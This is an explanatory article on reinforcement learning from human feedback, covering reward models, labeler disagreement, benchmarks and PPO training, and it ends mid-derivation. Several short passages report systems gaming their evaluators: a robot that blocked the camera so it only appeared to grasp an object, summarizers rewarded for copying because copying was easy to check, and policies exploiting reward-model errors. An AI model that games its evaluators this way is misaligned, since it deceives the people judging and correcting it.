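# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in instruction-following and web-search question answering

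## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is and where it came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of what those systems do. In the usual version for language models, the kind of program behind a chatbot, people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that the idea could work with modern neural networks, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made it famous.

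RLHF is now one stage of a longer process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the work after a model's initial training into fine-tuning on example answers, tuning to human preferences (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning against automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The automatic checks have driven much of the recent progress in reasoning. But Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that many realistic language tasks are hard to check reliably and automatically. Developers still rely on human preference for those tasks.

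### What a language model learns from text alone

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first phase of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce text, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats.

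That procedure makes no reference to what a user wants. In *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, Kahn (2022) relayed an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's GPT-3 might respond with more requests like it, about climate change or the big bang. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike said the model might also fail by giving an explanation of gravity and relativity far too advanced for the child. Both responses are plausible continuations of a web page that opens with such a request. The page could easily be a list of exercises for teachers, for example.

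Larger models do the same thing. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model with 405 billion parameters, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped. The base model also produced the correct name, but it showed no tendency to treat the text as a question and stop after answering it.

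Pretrained models can also give false answers. Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that pretraining favors plausible continuations, and when a model has not learned a fact, the most probable continuation is still a fluent, confident sentence. The training text also contains many errors that the model can reproduce. Users can get better behavior from a pretrained model by adding "please give me the answer" or a few worked examples to the prompt, though Hanada calls this inconvenient and of limited use.

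### The pipeline, followed with one prompt

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. A system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. For a language model the actions are tokens, so the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over answers. If *x* is the prompt and *y* an answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the policy π gives the whole answer the probability

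$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1})$$

which is just the probability of each token, given everything before it, multiplied together. Training changes these probabilities. In the standard recipe it does so in two rounds, with a round of data collection and a second model in between.

The first round, called supervised fine-tuning, uses demonstrations. A labeler, a person paid to write or compare answers, gets the request about the moon landing and writes a good reply in words a six-year-old would know. Developers collect thousands of such pairs and continue training the model on them. As in pretraining, they raise the probability of each next token, but they use much less text and choose it more carefully. Afterward, the model will usually answer the request instead of extending it.

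Now the fine-tuned model can produce candidates. Suppose it generates these two:

- Answer A: "Astronauts flew to the Moon in a big rocket. Two of them walked on it, picked up some rocks and came home."
- Answer B: "Astronauts flew to the Moon and floated around like balloons, because there is no gravity there!"

Both are short and friendly. B is livelier but wrong, since the Moon's gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's. A labeler sees the two side by side and marks one as better. Suppose she knows the physics and picks A. That mark is a comparison, and it is all the feedback she gives. She does not have to explain her choice or say how much better A is.

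Comparisons like hers become training data for the reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Developers adjust it until the answers labelers chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. After enough examples, it should score A above B, and it can also score moon-landing answers that no one has read.

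Developers need a reward model for that last ability, because reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt and people are too slow and expensive to supply them. In the final round, the policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable, so the policy produces more answers like A and fewer like B. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike anything it was trained on. They can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's answers and repeat the process.

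The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats training a reward model first and then the policy as the standard approach, but notes that methods such as direct preference optimization train on the comparisons without building an explicit reward model.

One reason not to stop after the demonstrations is that imitation doesn't penalize mistakes according to how serious they are. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that a model trained to match human-written text has no way to distinguish an invented fact from a slightly unusual choice of synonym. Such a model also learns to copy the poor demonstrations along with the good ones. A reward applies to the whole answer and can count against it. Imitation penalizes the words "no gravity" in B very little, because they are likely words, but they can make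 B lose the comparison.

The extra training for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). OpenAI suggested that the process mostly unlocks abilities the pretrained model already had, which fits Lambert's pair of answers about the president.

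### Why people compare instead of scoring or specifying

Without human feedback, a programmer would have to define in code what makes an explanation good for a six-year-old. Counting long words would catch some failures but miss B's error, and a policy trained against that count would soon learn to produce short words that explain nothing.

Even tasks that look simple can be hard to define with a formula. To teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, researchers at OpenAI spent two hours writing a formula that combined its height, rotation and speed. The robot learned to flip, but according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the result was much less elegant than the backflip it learned from a person who only said which of two video clips looked more like one. Few people could write that formula, and nobody could demonstrate the motion with a one-legged body, but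 almost anyone can recognize a backflip.

Labelers could grade answers instead of comparing them, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried grades from 1 to 10 first in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. A grade carries more information in principle, but two good labelers would use the scale differently, scores bunched around values such as 7 and 8, and everyone's standards drifted as the model improved and its answers changed. Comparisons avoid most of these problems because only the order of the two answers matters.

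A labeler may still find it hard to choose between two summaries when one is accurate but incomplete and the other covers everything but gets a name wrong. When the researchers on that project picked the best of four samples themselves, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### From backflips to summaries

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the modern pattern. Evaluators, mostly contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, chose between pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, taking three to five seconds per pair. A reward model learned from their choices while the policy trained against it. With 700 comparisons, the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, on all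 the robot tasks. Atari was harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the method equaled or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but fell well short on others. In Q*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Each curve for real human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences between the curves mean little. The more durable finding is that the method needed little human feedback. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did, and training the simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and under an hour of someone's time.

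The experiment also showed that if the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, instead of throughout it, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rally went on forever.

Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to language. They used the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and had labelers choose the best of four samples. The method worked quickly for style. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model's story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86% when it was vivid description.

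For summarization, by contrast, models trained on 60,000 comparisons became what the researchers called "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, while skipping irrelevant openings. Labelers preferred their summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. They also slightly preferred an even cruder method, which copied only the first three sentences.

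Copied summaries were more often accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts from each model and found 26 accurate from the model that copied, compared with 8 from a model trained only to imitate human summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. But accuracy alone does not explain why labelers ranked copied sentences so far above summaries that people had written with care. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text because it was a fast way to be sure a summary was accurate. If so, the model learned to copy partly because copying made its summaries easier to check.

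Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the labeling. They collected comparisons in large batches to leave time for quality checks, gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The team used 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts to produce the result that did the most to establish the method for language. Evaluators preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate, 43% of the time.

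Part of that gap arose because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their preference rate over the human-written summaries by about five percentage points, though a 6.7-billion-parameter version still won around 65% of the time. It is also unclear how well imitation would have done with equally good data, because the project used thousands of hours of labelers' time and the researchers could not put the same effort into high-quality demonstrations. Still, the models wrote good summaries of news articles, which they had never trained on, so their performance is difficult to attribute to the quirks of one dataset.

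The next step after summarization was to train models on whatever people ask for, rather than on a single task. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. WebGPT, another OpenAI system of the period, used human comparisons to learn to answer questions with web search.

### Approval and truth

All of these systems are trained on what an evaluator approved of, or on what a model predicts an evaluator would approve of. Ouyang and colleagues specify that this approval is mostly their labelers' and their own, and they distinguish it from any broader notion of "human values". Even well-chosen evaluators can reward only what they see. In one of OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a robot meant to pick up an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the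 object. The researchers solved that case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

The two answers about the Moon show the same problem in text. If the labeler had been in a hurry, or hadn't known that the Moon has gravity, she might well have picked B for its balloons. The reward model would have correctly predicted that people like B, and the policy would have shifted toward charming explanations that get the physics wrong. Hanada notes that labelers can also make the opposite error, marking down a correct answer because they cannot follow it.

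People can catch a false sentence about the Moon by looking it up, and a bad summary by reading the original post. Stiennon and colleagues chose summaries partly as practice for harder cases, and their goal for later work was to address tasks where people cannot easily evaluate what a model produces. It is an open question how far human approval can guide training on those tasks toward answers that are true, or that people would still want if they knew more.

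## Turning human rankings into a reward score

Labelers say which of two answers is better, but they don't supply the reward score. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model that can give any answer a numerical score. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper describes the whole process, including how often the labelers disagreed.

### How InstructGPT's labelers ranked answers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues chose them with a screening test in which candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, ranked model answers by quality, and wrote replies to sensitive requests. The researchers had done the flagging and ranking themselves, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they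 also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to spot sensitive speech about.

The labelers worked from written instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, they saw four to nine answers. They gave each answer an overall grade from 1 to 7 and marked whether it had particular faults, such as missing the point of the task or giving harmful advice. Then they ranked the answers from best to worst, and the reward model was trained only on these rankings.

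Ranking answers is an efficient way to collect comparisons. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 answers yield 6 pairs and 9 yield 36. The training set had about 33,000 prompts and roughly ten times as many pairs. Four-fifths of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor label each comparison.

If a labeler ranks nine answers, each answer appears in eight of the 36 resulting pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model trained on the same answer up to eight times in a single pass through the data. It overfit, meaning that it fit those particular answers too closely and got worse at predicting choices between new ones. The researchers fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before its parameters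 change. The loss averages over the pairs from each prompt, so a nine-answer ranking doesn't count six times as much as a four-answer one. Keeping the pairs together also saves computing time, because the model can score each of the nine answers once and then get all 36 comparisons by subtraction.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual link between choices and scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analyzing paired comparisons. Give each answer a positive strength *s*, and suppose that its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined:

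$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

An answer twice as strong as its rival wins two times out of three. A neural network's output can be any number, including a negative one, so developers let the network produce a score *r* and set *s* = e^*r*, which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^*r*_A gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

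Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Solving for the gap *r*_A − *r*_B gives the logarithm of the odds that people choose A.

Training looks for the parameters that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor for each pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the problem into one of minimizing a loss. If *r*_w is the score of the answer that the labeler preferred and *r*_l the score of the other one, each pair contributes

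$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Take the two answers about the Moon landing, the accurate one (A) and the one with the floating astronauts (B). Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that a labeler will prefer A with probability σ(0.8), or 69%. If she does, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If she picks B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Confident mistakes cost much more than that:

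| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer | Loss if the labeler agrees | Loss if she disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Each labeler's choice changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the opposite choice. If A scores 0.8 higher than B, the model predicts that a labeler will choose A with probability 0.69, so a vote for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.31 and a vote for B narrows it in proportion to 0.69. These changes cancel out when 69 labelers in 100 choose A. Given enough data, the gap therefore settles where the predicted probability matches the share of people who prefer A.

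The prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same result as 1.2 and 0.4, so a score means nothing on its own. A score of 2 on one prompt also doesn't indicate a better answer than a 1 on another, because labelers never compare answers to different prompts. Before starting reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that the demonstrations written by labelers averaged zero.

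The formula does not allow for ties. OpenAI's labeling interface encouraged labelers to mark answers of similar quality as tied, but the researchers dropped those pairs before training the reward model. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) kept ties and counted each one as half a vote for each answer. The loss on a tie is then lowest when the two scores are equal. When the scores differ by 0.8, the gradient of the loss with respect to that gap is 0.19, so training pushes them closer together. Dropping ties discards direct evidence that two answers are equally good, though comparisons with other answers can still give them similar scores.

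### How much signal the labels carry

InstructGPT's training labelers, who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. OpenAI hired a second group from the same companies, without the test, to evaluate the finished models. These labelers agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening probably doesn't explain the first group's agreement. In *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 randomly chosen samples.

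To test how well the reward model had learned general preferences, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained on data from four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the withheld group 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, so the models had mostly learned preferences that the labelers shared. But the withheld labelers belonged to the same team and worked from the same instructions, so the test provides little evidence about other people's preferences.

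The reward model's 72.4% accuracy should be judged against what is achievable, which is limited by disagreement among labelers. If every pair were equally hard, and each labeler picked the more popular answer with probability *p*, two labelers would agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 72.6% when *p* is about 84%. A perfect predictor, which always picks the more popular answer, would then be right 84% of the time. If labelers instead always agreed on the clear pairs and flipped a coin on the others, the perfect predictor would be right only 72.6% of the time. OpenAI's reward model could therefore have been close to the best possible or more than 11 points below it, and we can't tell which from the average agreement rate. Collecting several labels for each pair would help distinguish the pairs people disagree on from the ones they don't.

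### What a single score leaves out

A labeler may prefer the accurate Moon answer because it is accurate, because it is calmer, or because it came first on the screen, but the comparison doesn't record the reason. OpenAI's labelers did mark specific faults, and WebGPT's labelers annotated answers in considerable detail, but both projects trained their reward models only on the final preferences. The reward model has to infer the reasons from patterns across thousands of choices, and it can infer the wrong ones. The policy may later exploit these mistakes.

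A comparison also gives very little information about how much better the preferred answer is. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, measured this with data from a visual judgment experiment in which the size of the true difference was known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Response time carried more information about the size of the difference, 0.035 bits. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging bars is very different from judging essays, but the same limit applies to any single either-or choice, and labeling software could easily record response times.

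Developers can recover some of the lost strength of preference if they also collect ratings. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) added to the Bradley-Terry loss a margin that grew with the difference between the two ratings a scientist gave.

The more worrying problem, in Xing's analysis, is that labelers may split evenly for two different reasons. The answers may be about equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that is hard to notice, so that people decide on other grounds. If none of the labelers know that the Moon has gravity, they may divide evenly over whether they like the balloons. The Bradley-Terry model would then give the true answer and the false one the same score, and more votes from similar labelers would only make that result look more certain.

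Uneven attention can even make the fit rank a worse answer above a better one. In Xing's example, A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst. With one choice of numbers, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, perhaps because C's faults stand out more next to B. The majority is right about every pair, but the Bradley-Terry fit still puts B first. If each pair comes up equally often, the fit orders answers by their average win rate, which is 64% for B and 60% for A.

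Xing also tested whether a single scale could account for real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models and vote for one. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, 4.2% of the pattern could not be reproduced by any set of scores, compared with an expected 2.5% from sampling noise. The difference was statistically significant, but the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. A single scale lost only about 0.003 bits per vote, so it works well as a summary of which models people prefer overall. Because the votes pool many visitors and many kinds of question, we can't tell from them how well one score works for a particular prompt.

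### Whose preferences the score represents

Ouyang and colleagues list several groups whose preferences shaped InstructGPT, starting with the labelers, who produced the data. Of the 19 labelers who answered an anonymous survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three-quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree.

The researchers' instructions to labelers could change which answer won. While collecting training data, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, with some exceptions. The same labeler could therefore rank a helpful answer containing a false claim first for training but lower for the final evaluations. The researchers also suspected that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions because they had asked labelers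 to reward humility about what one knows.

OpenAI's customers had influence too, because they wrote most of the prompts on which labelers compared answers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which tilted the group toward the company's social networks. A customer's interests can also differ from its users' interests. For instance, a company might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible. Labelers saw only the prompt and the answers, so they didn't know where the text would end up.

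Ouyang and colleagues wrote that no system could match everyone's preferences at once, and they did not argue that they had asked the right people. They suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, labelers from that group might deserve extra weight.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) looked for the opinions that end up in finished reward models. She had seven openly available models score every option in multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, then converted the scores into a distribution of opinion to compare with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely a model matched people in general depended mainly on the model, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models (average rank correlation 0.67). The closest match was with people from the American South who had less formal education. Prompting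 the models to take a particular group's point of view did not overcome their biases. The results suggest that the models' leanings are not random, but they are weak evidence about how a chatbot trained on one of these models would behave, because bare survey options are very different from the long answers that reward models usually score.

### Averaging people who disagree

The Bradley-Terry loss fits a single reward model to everyone's comparisons, even when people disagree. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result as the preferences of a "mythical user" who best explains all the comparisons. These preferences can be a poor guide to what would satisfy real people on average.

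Suppose 60% of users mildly prefer answer A. It beats B by 2 points on their personal scales, so they choose it 88% of the time. The other 40% strongly dislike A, which trails B by 8 points on their scales, so they choose B almost every time. In the pooled data A wins 53% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. But averaged over all users, B is better by 2 points, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 8 = −2. The two results differ because each comparison counts as one vote, however strongly the person feels. Averaging the points assumes that different people's satisfaction can be added up, which philosophers and economists have long disputed.

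Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best average satisfaction any policy could achieve to the average satisfaction a given training method achieves. Their bounds use β, a number that measures how sharply people's choices follow their preferences. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, even with unlimited comparisons. RLHF's distortion is at least about β and at most on the order of β² when training doesn't limit how far the policy can move from its starting model. Developers normally do set such a limit, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, has a distortion of about β/2 with or without the limit.

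These guarantees are for the worst-case population, and ordinary users may be much less difficult to align a model with. Haghtalab has since co-written another paper, with Oko, Ulichney and Bao, whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites it.

Gölz and colleagues also show that, without the tie to the starting model, RLHF amounts to the Borda count, an election rule that picks the candidate with the highest average win rate. Voters can manipulate this rule. For example, a labeler who wants A to win can rank A's strongest rival last, even if she doesn't think it is the worst. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that labelers therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Other losses correspond to other voting rules, and *Differential Voting* (2026)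 concludes that choosing a loss is a decision about how to reconcile conflicting preferences as well as a statistical one.

Experts also disagree when they grade responses. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists grade 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages. After spending 90 minutes together going over the scales and discussing practice cases, each psychiatrist graded every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the risk of harm. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences among the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Values under 0.40 conventionally count as poor reliability. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting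 suicidal thoughts, by an average of about 0.6 points in each category, and least about those on attention deficit disorder, by an average of 0.46.

Interviews helped explain the grades. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 for boundaries and disclaimers because she wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The average of their grades matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

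Part of this disagreement would disappear if the psychiatrists compared responses instead of grading them. One of them graded about half a point higher than the others overall, and a consistent difference like this does not affect which of two responses a person prefers. But they also had different standards, so they could easily choose differently between a response with an explicit disclaimer and a warmer one without it. Three people are too few to show how common such splits are in psychiatry, but their disagreement shows that shared training and a detailed scoring guide do not guarantee agreement.

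Researchers treat disagreement among annotators in conflicting ways. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is, infers the true label from noisy ones, and gives more weight to pairs on which people agree. It improved results on standard tests. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement often reflects several valid judgments, and cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

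The better approach depends on why labelers disagree. If some were rushing, or didn't know about the Moon's gravity, it makes sense to trust the others more. If labelers disagree about how directly a chatbot should speak to someone in crisis, there may be no correct label, and favoring pairs with a consensus would give the least weight to some of the most dangerous cases.

### How well reward models predict people's choices

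Reward models have become larger since InstructGPT, but human choices are still hard to predict. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs of answers for which people had voted for a clear winner. A publicly available model picked the winner 57% of the time on coding questions, 60% on general ones and 71% on mathematics. A proprietary model scored 74% on coding, 74% on general questions and 88% on mathematics. The samples were small, between 120 and 376 pairs per subject. Leaving out ties should also make the task easier than predicting every human judgment.

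Reward models can perform much worse when the people or the subject are unfamiliar. Bao and colleagues asked 6,749 scientists to rate research ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers, then tested whether reward models could tell which of two ideas a scientist had rated higher. Three of the top models on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, did about as well as chance. The best of them agreed with the scientists 53% of the time on which idea was more feasible, 55% on which was more likely to be true, and 49% on which was more novel.

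The researchers then trained their own reward model on the scientists' ratings. In biology it reached 62%, 67% and 69% on the same three questions. For comparison, they took pairs of papers submitted to the same conference and ranked each pair twice, first using one review of each paper and then using a second review by someone else. The two rankings agreed 61% of the time. Reviewing papers is a different task, so the comparison is only rough. Still, the scientists' preferences were predictable to some extent, and the general-purpose models had not learned them.

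Scores are higher on the original RewardBench. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the best models exceeded 95%, but also that GPT-4 had decided some of the benchmark's correct answers, which gave an advantage to reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. In the same comparison, the top scores on two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, were 70.1% and 64.3%.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a more difficult replacement with 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that earlier tests had not used. For most prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the one acceptable answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The best model averaged 84.1% but scored 66.3% on requests with precise constraints, such as avoiding the letter "u". A separate group of questions has several correct answers, like naming a color of the rainbow.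 A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly favoring one correct answer over another.

RewardBench 2 mostly measures whether a reward model can recognize correct, safe and relevant answers. Malik and colleagues chose this over human preferences, which they considered too subjective, so a high score doesn't mean that the model predicts what people like. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a test that comes closer to measuring that, PPE Preference, which uses 16,000 pairs of answers that people judged on Chatbot Arena.

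Whether a better reward model produces better answers depends on how developers use it. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from the same language model. Reward models with higher benchmark scores generally picked better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. They also used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they had started from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different prompts.

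## Training the language model against the reward

Once developers have a reward model that can score any answer, they can use it to train the language model. For both InstructGPT and WebGPT, OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy through many small updates. Many developers have since moved to simpler algorithms, but most of these have the same goal of achieving a high reward without moving the model too far from where it started.

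### One step of PPO

A step begins with a prompt, such as the request about the moon landing. The policy generates an answer, say answer B, the one with the balloons. The reward model then gives the finished text a score, such as 0.4. In InstructGPT's training, the episode ends there.

The training program then subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty for each token is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. If the frozen model gave "balloons" a probability of 0.1 and the policy now gives it 0.2, the penalty is β log 2, or about 0.014 at InstructGPT's setting of β = 0.02. If a token has become less probable, its penalty is negative, which slightly raises the reward. Averaged over the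 policy's answers, the total penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is never negative.

A score of 0.4 might be excellent for a hard request and poor for an easy one, so PPO needs a baseline. It trains a value function, another network that predicts how much reward is still to come from the prompt and the tokens so far. A token's advantage measures how much better the result was than the value function predicted. The simplest estimate is the reward that followed minus the prediction just before the token. If the value function predicted 0.9 at the start of answer B, this estimate would give the harmless words "Astronauts flew to the Moon" a negative advantage because the answer scored low. OpenAI used generalized advantage estimation, which can also take into account how the prediction changes from one token to the next. More of the negative advantage can then go to "no gravity" if the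 predicted reward dropped there.

The last part of the step is the update, which makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. PPO limits these changes. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled the answer, and let *A* be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

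where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2. If a token started at a probability of 0.30 and has a positive advantage, the objective offers no further gain once the probability passes 0.36. With a negative advantage, the gain stops below 0.24. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two values, the clip has no effect on a token that has moved in the wrong direction, and training can still correct it.

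The limit matters because the policy changes while it trains on old answers. According to Ouyang and colleagues, each round of InstructGPT's training used 512 answers in eight groups of 64, with an update after each group, so by the eighth group the answers came from a slightly outdated policy. The clip restrains how far the policy moves in one round, while the KL penalty restrains its total drift from the fine-tuned model. The full run covered 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, which works out to 500 rounds. People judged none of those answers during training.

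PPO requires a lot of computation, partly because it uses four networks: the policy, the frozen model, the reward model and the value function. OpenAI kept the reward model and value function at 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was less stable, and using one would have required much more computation. The value function started as a copy of the reward model.

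### The InstructGPT objective

The complete quantity that InstructGPT's training maximizes has three terms. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the fine-tuned model it started from, it is

$$E_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \,\right] + \gamma\, E_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

where *E* means an average. The first term is the reward model's score for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The second is the KL penalty. It appears here for the whole answer, but it equals the sum of the charges on the tokens, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

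The third term is the log probability that the policy gives to ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data. Raising it is also the goal of pretraining, so the model continues to train on next-token prediction while it learns from the reward. Ouyang and colleagues call this version PPO-ptx and usually use "InstructGPT" to refer to it. They set the term's weight, γ, to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode. Setting γ to zero gives plain PPO.

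OpenAI added the pretraining term because plain PPO made the model worse on some standard language benchmarks. The researchers also tried strengthening the KL penalty on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, with values of β up to 2, a hundred times the usual setting. The losses remained and the reward fell sharply, even though they measured the penalty from the original pretrained model in that test. This is likely because the penalty depends only on the policy's answers to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. It doesn't directly limit changes in how the model handles other text, which the pretraining term does cover.

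### The ideal solution

Without the pretraining term, the best possible policy has an exact formula. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The reward *r*(*y*) equals β log e^(*r*(*y*)/β), so the two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, but its values don't add up to one. Let *Z* be their sum, and define

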